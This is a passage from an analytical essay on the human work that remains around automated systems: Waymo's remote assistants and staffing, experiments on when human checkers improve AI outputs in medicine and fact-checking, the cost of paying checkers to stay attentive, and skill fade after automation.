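A Waymo car sends a request when its software meets something ambiguous, and the next free assistant with the right certification answers, usually within seconds. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is clean or empty. In harder cases the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle, and the car's software can reject the suggestion. Nobody watches a particular car or group of cars, which is largely why one person can serve so many.

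Waymo has divided this work into layers, as the knowledge-hierarchy model predicts. About half the assistants work in the Philippines and handle ordinary requests. A more senior group, all in the United States, deals with collisions, talks to police and passengers, and arranges towing. That group also has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February had used it only in training.

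Other companies use remote staff differently. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. Amazon's Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and may make fewer taxis available when the staff are overloaded, so staffing can still limit how much service the taxis provide.

Motional, another developer, has disclosed that about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 involved getting around unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026 this share had fallen to about 6 percent, after Motional improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. The remaining requests involve situations such as strange traffic controls at pick-up points and emergency scenes.

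These percentages don't measure how much human work disappeared. Suppose Motional's staff used to handle 100 requests a day, 90 of them about obstacles. If the number of other requests stayed at ten, the total fell to about 11. If the total stayed at 100, other requests rose from 10 to 94. Motional has not published the totals, but the first possibility seems closer to the truth for a given number of miles, because better lane changes would not create new kinds of difficulty.

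### Have the cars needed less help?

Waymo told Senator Markey that software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, and that it expected this to continue and would adjust staffing to match. It kept the rate confidential as a trade secret. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff step in.

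California's data provide an independent but narrower measure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops in the third quarter of 2026 where the remote team helped a car.

| Waymo in California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.1 million |
| Miles driven | 28 million | 33 million |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |
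| Assisted stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Assisted stops per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Collisions per mile fell by about 40 percent, while assisted stops per mile did not fall. Almost half the miles in the third quarter carried no passenger, up from 41 percent, so assisted stops per ride rose by about a fifth. The same could happen in an office if its agents made fewer mistakes but spent more of their time on work that no customer paid for.

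This does not refute Waymo's claim. Most requests never lead to a long stop, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend. Waymo also argues that nobody can be sure the car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews each stop.

Expansion may also hide an improvement. Suppose the rate on familiar roads fell from 4.9 to 4.0 stops per 1,000 miles, while 18 percent of driving moved to new roads with a rate of 9. The average would still be 4.9. Something like this is plausible, because Waymo was bringing back freeway rides and preparing new territory that summer. Firms often give a better system harder work, and exceptions then stay common even though the system has improved at everything it did before.

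The stops also seem to take up little of the assistants' day. If California's rate had applied to the whole fleet in February, each assistant on duty would have handled one such stop about every 36 minutes. They must spend the rest of their time on shorter requests, cleanliness checks, collisions or waiting. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. The number of exceptions therefore depends partly on how long Waymo has its cars wait before sending a request. Waiting a few seconds longer would save human time but leave some cars blocking traffic. The manager of an accounts office makes a similar choice when she sets the amount above which an agent must ask for approval.

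### Growth in rides

Waymo gave 72,595 rides in California in December 2023, according to regulatory filings compiled by Platform Aeronaut, and Hubbard reports 1,528,823 in September 2026, about 21 times as many. Remote assistants' time per ride would have had to fall by about 95 percent for their total hours in the state to stay the same. Nothing in the public record suggests a fall that large, so Waymo has very probably needed more remote assistants over this period, even if each car needs them less.

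That growth is slowing, though. The table shows how far human time per ride would have to fall each year to cancel it out.

| September to September | Growth in California rides | Fall in human time per ride that keeps total hours level |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | 187% | 65% |
| 2025 to 2026 | 50% | 33% |

If assistants' time per ride falls by 40 percent a year, their total hours rise in the first period and fall in the second. A growing service can therefore add supervisors for years and then begin to cut them, even if the technology improves at a constant pace.

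Waymo can also grow without any increase in total taxi rides. Suppose people in a city take a million taxi rides a week, and Waymo goes from providing none of them to providing 300,000 that human drivers used to provide. The drivers lose 150,000 hours of work a week, and the remote assistants gain about 8,800. For remote assistance alone to replace the lost hours, Waymo would have to provide about 5 million rides a week.

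### A blackout in San Francisco

An average number of vehicles per assistant also doesn't account for many exceptions arriving at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's regulator that these requests began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars waited at the intersections. Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later.

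Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that the regulator classes as needing outside help. That is about 145 an hour in part of one city, compared with an average of about 73 an hour across all of California in the third quarter of 2026, when more cars were on the road. Over 96 percent of the blackout stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the cars in the rest. Some of the stops did not involve dark signals, since the blackout also caused heavy congestion.

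Such a surge greatly increases the number of assistants a company needs. Suppose each request takes an assistant half a minute, so that she can answer 120 an hour. Seven assistants can keep up with 800 cars if each car sends one request an hour, but the company needs 134 if each car sends one every three minutes.

On an ordinary day, when requests are mostly independent of each other, a large fleet needs fewer assistants per car. The number of busy assistants varies around its average by roughly the square root of that average. With 25 busy on average, the typical variation is 5, and a company that staffs for twice that variation needs 35 people on duty. A fleet four times as large has 100 busy on average and a typical variation of 10, so it needs 120 people rather than 140. Each assistant therefore serves 17 percent more cars with the same software. Part of any improvement in Waymo's ratio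 of cars to assistants could come from having a larger fleet.

A blackout removes that advantage because it affects every car at once. An accounts office would face a similar surge if a bank changed its statement format overnight and every reconciliation failed. If the firm had cut its staff to match the average number of exceptions, it would have no extra people to handle the surge.

Waymo responded by setting up alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Marking a region once can replace hundreds of separate answers. Waymo did not promise a larger permanent staff. The episode supports the fourth view, because a new kind of exception created a lot of human work once and should create much less the next time.

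### When people return to the driver's seat

The number of people a system needs can also rise again. On 11 November 2026 California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, six days after three of them drove into a construction zone. The department said similar incidents had happened in May. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company then stopped commercial freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Each test car needs its own specialist, while the fleet as a whole has one remote assistant for every 43 vehicles.

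More remote staff might not have prevented this. An assistant who answers requests can help only if the software detects that something is wrong. A car can drive into a construction zone without requesting help, and an agent can pay a fraudulent invoice without flagging it. Counting exceptions measures only the work that reaches people, so a system that doesn't detect its errors can appear to need very little supervision.

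The people who help these systems can also give wrong answers. Senator Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

### Pay and the kind of work left

Waymo's letter covers the assistants' training, licences and shifts but not their pay. The work takes skill, since assistants must pass a test for each type of request and recertify every six months. But assistants in the Philippines need a local driving licence with a clean record, good English, a drug test and the company's training. Many people can meet these requirements, and Waymo can hire where wages are much lower than in American cities, so the assistants' pay may be low even though the service depends on them.

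May Mobility, a smaller company, by contrast strongly prefers assistants with experience of autonomous vehicles and a degree in a related field, and requires all of them to have a US licence. So the level of skill needed for the job that remains after automation varies with how the company divides the exceptions and where it is willing to hire.

Some of the remaining tasks are physical and need little training. A Waymo car cannot drive away if a passenger leaves a door open, and Fortune (2026) cites reports that gig workers earn up to $24 for closing one and up to $80 for a tow. Finding the car can take up to an hour, so $24 may be an hour's pay before fuel. This work could disappear entirely once the cars have self-closing doors.

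Drivers who compete with driverless taxis may lose pay before they lose their jobs. Landymore (2026), in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*, reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says its members are already earning less because of Waymo. The union has an interest in making this claim, and a fair test would compare drivers' hourly earnings in Atlanta with those in similar cities without driverless taxis.

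### Coding agents and the reading that nobody did

The software rewrites described earlier show an even larger fall in human time per unit. Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun in 11 days instead of an estimated 750 working days, so it would take 68 such projects to keep three engineers busy for a year. But nobody would have done the rewrite by hand, so the agents created 11 days of supervisory work without displacing any.

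GitHub's team reviewed its Copilot rewrite more closely, but it avoided reading much of the code by relying on tests and gradual releases. Reading all 800,000 lines at 300 lines an hour would have taken about 2,700 hours, enough to occupy four or five people full time for the whole 14.5 weeks.

More output creates more work for people only to the extent that they keep checking each piece of it. If agents write ten times as much code, engineers who still read all of it have ten times as much to read, while those who read only a tenth read the same amount as before. The number of lines an agent produces is therefore a poor guide to how many reviewers a company will employ.

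### What a fuller record would need

Waymo has published its staffing figure for only one date. By September 2026 it was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, up from six cities in February, but Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, notes that it does not disclose its exact fleet sizes. If the fleet has doubled to 6,000 and 100 assistants are now on duty, each serves 60 vehicles instead of 43, but the number of jobs has still grown by over 40 percent. If 200 are on duty, each serves 30. A second count of vehicles and assistants would distinguish these cases, and a count of requests would show whether better software or a larger pool explained any increase in vehicles per assistant.

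When workers are paid by the unit, pay has to be measured separately from the number of jobs. A translator who gets 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour earns $40 an hour. If she instead edits machine translations at 800 words an hour for 5 cents a word, she still earns $40, but the agency needs half as many translators unless it sells twice as many words. If the rate drops to 4 cents, her hourly pay falls to $32, even if demand doubles and every translator keeps her job. Records of volume alone or rates per word alone would not show the effects on both jobs and pay.

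Staff numbers can also stay level after the work has lost most of its value. A weather office that keeps one forecaster on duty at all hours needs at least five people, however good its computer models are. Suppose the models' average temperature error falls from 4 degrees to 2, and the forecasters remove a tenth of the error in both cases. Their contribution drops from 0.4 degrees to 0.2, but the office still employs five. To find out whether it needs them, the office would have to compare the models' forecasts with the versions the forecasters changed, year by year, and separately for ordinary days and dangerous storms.

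## Does a human checker still improve the result?

A person who corrects a machine's output improves it only if the corrections remove more mistakes than they introduce. To test this, researchers compare the accuracy of the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. They call it complementarity when the pair is more accurate than either one alone. A pair can also be more accurate than the person but less accurate than the machine, in which case AI improves the person's work but the firm would get better results from the machine alone.

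A human checker improves on the machine's result only if she knows something the machine does not and recognises when to overrule it. A supervisor who knows that a supplier bills twice every December can catch a mistake that an AI agent would miss. But she makes the results worse if she also rejects twenty genuine invoices because they look odd to her.

### When overruling helps

Suppose an agent decides whether to approve 100 invoices and gets 90 right, while the supervisor would get 80 right on her own. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 72 invoices and both are wrong on 2. The agent alone is right on 18, and the supervisor alone on 8. She has the final say, so the result depends on how she decides the 26 invoices on which they disagree.

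| What she overrules | Agent's mistakes corrected | Right answers spoiled | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Every disagreement | 8 | 18 | 80 |
| Half the disagreements, at random | 4 | 9 | 85 |
| Mostly the agent's mistakes | 6 | 2 | 94 |
| Only the agent's mistakes | 8 | 0 | 98 |

The checker's own accuracy is 80 percent in every row, but she can raise the final accuracy from the agent's 90 percent to 98 percent or lower it to 80 percent. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the machine is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they both gave, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones.

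A better agent makes that harder. Suppose the agent's accuracy rises to 99 percent while the supervisor's stays at 80 percent. They now disagree on 206 invoices in every 1,000, and she is right on only 8 of those. The odds against her were about 2 to 1 and are now about 25 to 1. A vague doubt might have justified an override before, but now she needs stronger evidence, such as confirmation from a phone call to the supplier.

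### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare results across different tests, such as a test of doctors and a test of students. On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

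The effect depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did, the pair beat both by 0.46, and when the AI did, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. For example, one study in the pool used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. People identified birds in pictures with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine that does it.

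Nearly all of those experiments predate current chatbots. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks that shortfall to 0.20, so the increase from 0.23 in the earlier analysis does not mean that teamwork has got worse.

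In the newer analysis, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Only three of the earlier experiments had fixed such a division in advance. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed from the rest in other ways.

AI agents did nearly all the work for the 2026 analysis, from finding papers to copying out the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. The model found no wrong figures, though a sample that small could miss a modest error rate. A bigger limitation is that the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which are slow to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind today's best. As models improve, more tasks should move into the group where the AI is better alone, and the analysis found that adding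 a person to such tasks made the results worse.

### Experts who overrule too often

Campagner and colleagues also counted overrides in seven studies of medical diagnosis. In each study, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

| What they diagnosed | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
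| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart rhythms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal fractures | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the last three studies, clinicians using the AI did better than either clinicians or the AI alone, and in all three the unaided clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the unaided clinicians, and clinicians using it did worse than the AI alone. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

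Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But in their own data on the four studies where the pair fell short, clinicians deferred to the AI too seldom. Those who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time, but those who were wrong when the AI was right also kept theirs 59 to 84 percent of the time, perhaps because they had already committed to a diagnosis.

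*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, which the AI was never given. The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's estimates moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4 percent.

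The AI's estimates helped the radiologists when they gave a disease a very low probability, and made their judgments worse when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. The radiologists gave the estimates too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own readings although both came from the same image. An accounts supervisor would make the second error if she became more confident in a total because an AI agent had read the same figure from the same misprinted invoice.

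A statistical formula that combined each radiologist's judgment with the AI's was more accurate than the AI alone. The radiologists therefore had useful knowledge that the AI lacked, but they could not tell when to rely on that knowledge. Accuracy meant agreement with a panel of five specialists, since many of these diseases have no definitive test. The AI was a 2019 design that read only images.

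Radiologists agree with an AI more often as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and over 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 percent by the second year. The drop is an improvement if they had been dismissing real clots, but not if they stopped catching false alarms. Patient deaths did not change, which makes a large harm unlikely but doesn't show whether the remaining rejections were right.

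### Dividing the cases by the AI's confidence

Firms can accept the AI's answer when it is confident and send people only the remaining cases, so that people can't introduce errors where the AI is most reliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate.

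Jain and colleagues' AI checker searched the web, judged each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that verdict. It was right on 87.7 percent of sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for the average human rater and 80.6 percent for a majority vote of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or less, it was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Giving only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The researchers picked the cut-off partly because it worked best on these same sentences, so a new set might show a slightly smaller gain.

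They then tried nine ways of helping the raters with the hard sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict helped a great deal when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than without help. When raters saw only the search results and quotations from the sources, their accuracy rose from 71 to 79 percent where the AI was right and did not fall where it was wrong. With this help and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent.

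When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of raters, who had become more practised, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. Dividing the cases still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3 percent.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found much the same with members of the public and OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. The AI alone judged 73.3 percent of statements correctly. Accuracy was 72.3 percent when people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case, and 74.9 percent when the cases were divided between people and the AI by confidence. In the divided arrangement, hiding the AI's estimate made almost no difference on the cases given to people.

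### What a better model does to the human share

In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen to their fact-checking results if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| A person decides every case, seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Share of cases that should go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |
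| Gain from sending them, compared with AI alone | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

With GPT-4o, having a person decide every case was slightly better than having no person, but with Sol the same person makes the result worse by more than three points. Under the best arrangement with Sol, people still get about one case in seven but hardly improve the result. For every 10,000 statements, they would check 1,390 to gain about 40 correct answers. That is 35 checks for each extra correct answer, compared with about 20 with GPT-4o. At the 47 seconds participants spent on an average statement, the human time for each extra correct answer rises from about 15 minutes to 27. Whether checking is worth that time depends on how serious an error is, as in the break-even rule for checking.

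These figures come from a calculation, not a new trial. Agarwal and colleagues assume that people respond to a stated probability of, say, 60 percent in the same way whichever model it comes from. The figures may also understate Sol's accuracy. When the researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors, they found that the reference answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If the same share of all its apparent errors were like this, Sol's true error rate would be closer to 5 percent than 14, though 20 cases is a small sample.

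Sol and DeepMind's checker have similar overall accuracy, and each would leave about a seventh of the cases to people. Yet people added 1.6 points to DeepMind's system even without help, four times as much as they are likely to add to Sol. This seems to be because DeepMind's checker was little better than chance on the sentences it handed over, while Sol is nearly as good as its human checkers on most of the statements it would hand over. To learn what its supervisor contributes, an accounts office should therefore look at how the agent does on the invoices it is unsure about, since its overall error rate is a poor guide to that.

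### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that outperform them. In "freestyle" chess, players may use computers however they like during a game. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* lists eight large freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Programs were already stronger than any human player, but teams of people and programs still beat the best programs playing alone. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary PCs beat grandmasters who also had computers. Successful players said they had learned where their program was weak and stepped in there, which is the skill the radiologists lacked.

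Programs alone later overtook the teams, by about 2014 according to a common estimate. The tournament series ended in 2008, so no continuous record shows exactly when. The best chess programs now have ratings roughly 800 points above the best human players, a gap at which the weaker side would expect about one point from a hundred games. The comparison is rough because people and top programs seldom play each other.

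For several years, people improved the play of machines that could easily beat them. This suggests that a supervisor may still be useful after an agent overtakes her. But she may later stop being useful, even if her own skill doesn't decline, because developers remove the weaknesses she knew about.

However, it is unusually hard for a human to improve the result in chess, because both sides see the whole board, the aim never changes, and there is nobody to ask for more information.

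### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments resemble chess more than office work. The person and the AI usually see the same material, one case at a time, and every mistake counts equally. The AI is also wrong fairly often, in 12 to 30 percent of cases in the studies above, whereas an agent that a firm trusts with payments may be wrong in one case in a thousand. People tend to make less effort when the AI is nearly always right, so in this respect the experiments probably overstate how much a human checker helps.

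A human checker can improve the result by using information the machine lacks. The clinical histories improved the radiologists' diagnoses, and an accounts supervisor often knows things that are not on the invoice. How long this advantage lasts depends on why the machine lacks the information. Hospitals kept the histories out of the AI's training data largely for legal and practical reasons, and a firm can overcome similar obstacles by giving an agent access to its contracts and email. But the firm cannot so easily give the agent what a supplier told the supervisor by phone, unless she writes it down.

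Goals also change. Suppose a company runs short of cash and decides to pay its smallest suppliers first. An agent that still follows the old policy will get many payments wrong, even though it is following its instructions correctly. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the better judges of what people want. This is a good reason to have a person set the agent's instructions, but a weak reason to have her check each invoice, because she only needs to tell the agent about the new policy once.

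Counting every mistake equally can also misstate a checker's value. Suppose a supervisor wrongly holds up 20 payments, at a cost of $30 each in delay, and stops one fraudulent payment of $60,000. By that count she has made the result worse, because she added 20 errors and removed one, but she has saved the firm $59,400. She could also reduce the number of errors and still lose the firm money, if she corrected many trivial ones but overruled the agent's one correct warning of fraud.

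Some failures show up only across many cases. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting individual outputs from watching a system's results over days or weeks, which can reveal that its performance is drifting or that it treats some groups unfairly. An agent might reject 4 percent of invoices from small suppliers and 1 percent from large ones, with a plausible reason each time. A supervisor who never improves on the agent's individual decisions could still notice the difference in the monthly totals. But reading those totals takes a few hours, and one person can do it for many agents.

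## What it takes to keep human checkers attentive and skilled

A person can improve on a machine's output only if she is paying attention and still knows the work. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation makes both difficult. Engineers who automate an industrial plant leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, which in practice means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

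Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making the operator write a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It is also odd to ask the operator to judge whether the machine is doing the job properly, when the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator.

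Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than ordinary operation, because something unusual has happened. But an experienced operator who has only watched for a year may be no more skilled than an inexperienced one. She also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to find out. Similarly, if agents have handled a supplier's invoices for a year, an accounts supervisor who has to settle a dispute with that supplier would have to start by reading the file.

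Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. The best systems, which rarely need help, may therefore need the most spending on training. She argued from earlier research and did not measure how much performance falls. Some of her argument applies less to offices, where few exceptions need an answer within seconds.

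### What it costs to pay for attention

An employer can't see how carefully someone reads an invoice. Suppose a proper check costs the supervisor $5 worth of effort and catches 60 percent of errors. The firm finds out later whether each invoice was right, and pays her a bonus B for every correct one. If e is the agent's error rate, she gets the bonus with probability 1 − e when she approves the invoice unread, and with probability 1 − e + 0.6 × e when she checks it. Checking is worth her while only if

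B × e × 0.6 ≥ $5, or B ≥ $5 / (0.6 × e)

| Agent's error rate | Invoices that earn the bonus unchecked | Smallest bonus that makes checking worthwhile | Loss per error that would justify paying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent | $167 | $5,400 |
| 1 percent | 99 percent | $833 | $138,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent | $8,333 | $13.9 million |

The firm pays the bonus on almost every invoice, but the check changes the result on very few. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the $5 check is worth doing if an error costs more than $8,333, but paying the bonus is worthwhile only if an error costs nearly $14 million. Between those amounts, the firm would benefit from a careful check but would lose money by paying the bonus needed to motivate one.

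Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at Wharton, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they expect firms may respond by delaying better AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Relying on AI alone would remove the human checker earlier than the break-even rule for checking predicts.

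Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, proved that the problem extends beyond simple bonuses. If the firm pays a fixed amount per correct output, or per correct output in a random spot check, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/e as the error rate e falls. Under any scheme based only on accuracy, including group targets and comparisons between checkers, expected pay must still grow without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e. This second bound is much weaker, because when the error rate falls from 5 to 0.1 percent, 1/e rises fiftyfold but its logarithm only a little more than doubles.

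A cleverer scheme can be far cheaper. Suppose the firm pays a single bonus for any month in which all 1,000 invoices are right. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a supervisor who checks nothing has a 37 percent chance of such a month, and one who checks everything has a 67 percent chance. A bonus of about $16,500 is then enough to make her $5,000 of effort worthwhile, at an expected cost of $11 per invoice instead of $8,330. But if the error rate drops to 0.001 percent, nearly every month is perfect even without checking, and the expected cost rises to about $840 per invoice.

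The proof assumes that checkers weigh only money against effort and that the firm cannot fine them. Real supervisors also check because they take pride in their work or fear for their jobs. In this example, fear of dismissal alone would be enough to make the supervisor check if losing the job cost her more than $8,333. But even a careful supervisor who checked 5,000 invoices a year would miss about two errors, so a firm that dismissed people for a single mistake would soon dismiss careful supervisors too.

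If a firm insists on a human checker, better AI may even benefit her. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, model investment projects that people and AI carry out together. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks, so employers have to pay workers more to get them to put in effort. In the model, AI can raise both this extra pay and the demand for workers.

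### Planting errors on purpose

Yin and colleagues propose paying checkers a bonus for catching planted errors, which do not become rarer as the AI improves. The firm secretly makes the AI's answer wrong on a small share of tasks whose right answers it already knows. Suppose it plants errors in 50 of 1,000 invoices and pays $167 for each one caught. A checker who reviews every invoice catches 30 and earns about $5,000, enough to compensate her for the effort. The firm spends about $5 per invoice on bonuses whether the AI's own error rate is 5 percent or 0.1 percent.

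This removes the extra cost of motivating the supervisor to check, but not the cost of her effort, which is still $8,333 for each real error she finds when the error rate is 0.1 percent.

The planted errors must also look like the AI's own mistakes, or the checker will learn to spot the fakes. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's earlier mistakes that people corrected, though a firm needs a stock of them. In simulations with survey and protein data, their full method, which also selects the cases most worth labelling, cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70 to 80 percent. Those simulations used equations to represent the checkers, so the result does not show how employees would react.

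### Less effort and rare errors

Experiments support part of the theory. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 applicants to interview for a software job that required mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical ability, so the right answers were known. Some recruiters got advice from an AI that was right about 85 percent of the time, some from one that was right about 75 percent, and others got perfect advice or none. They knew how accurate their AI was and could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

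Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application, opened more of the information and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate on average than those with the 85 percent AI, but the difference was statistically significant only when Dell'Acqua weighted decisions by the recruiters' confidence, not in the plain share of correct decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI.

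Dell'Acqua concludes that firms may sometimes want a lower-quality AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters still did worse than the algorithm alone. The experiment is good evidence that people make less effort when they know the AI is better, but it is a poor reason to buy a worse AI, because on these results the firm could have made better decisions without the recruiters.

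Bonuses can restore some of a checker's effort. In an experiment reported in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), people without suitable incentives tended to accept the AI's recommendation even when their own judgment would have been better. Bonuses aimed at the cases where human judgment was most likely to help improved the combined result of person and AI. The bonuses also increased mental load, so people finished fewer tasks, and led some people to reject the AI's advice when it was clearly better.

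Trying harder may not be enough to catch rare errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a field experiment in which people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became less common. When only 10 percent of cases contained a target, people in one version of the experiment missed more than half of them. An agent that firms trust with payments might be wrong in only one case in a thousand.

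Adding checkers does not solve this problem and can make it worse. If each of nine people independently misses 40 percent of errors, a majority vote misses 27 percent. If each misses 55 percent, the vote misses 62 percent. The same reversal appeared in the field experiment, where adding judgments reduced misses in most conditions, but not in the one in which individuals already missed more than half.

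Experts do not necessarily do much better. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in about a quarter of an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 44 percent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. A supervisor with the same rates who checked 10,000 invoices, ten of them wrong, would catch about four errors and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms. Because almost all her objections would be mistaken, she would probably start to object less after a few weeks.

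People may also put in less effort because they overrate the AI. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models workers who divide limited time between doing each project well and doing more projects. In the model, a larger and more capable AI always raises total output if workers judge it correctly. If they overrate it, they cut their effort per project too far, and over some range a more capable AI lowers total output. Workers who underrate it still gain from improvements, but more slowly.

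Qi and Wang derived that paradox mathematically and have not observed it in a workplace. But people do misjudge AI. Qi and Wang cite an experiment by the research group METR in which experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them over 20 percent faster. The programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with the tools and afterwards still believed they had saved time. The experiment used tools from early 2025, and current ones are much better, but the error was in people's judgment of their own work.

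Qi and Wang suggest telling workers accurately what the AI can do, or charging them part of the AI's cost so that they use it on fewer projects and put more effort into each. An accounts office could quite easily provide such information by showing its supervisor the AI's error rates for each kind of invoice last month.

### Skills that fade without practice

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors performed worse without AI after they had begun using it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Some took place in the three months before the centres introduced AI that points out growths, and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors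 found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

The study had no comparison group, so different patients or a seasonal change could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may have kept the skill but stopped searching as hard once they got used to having help.

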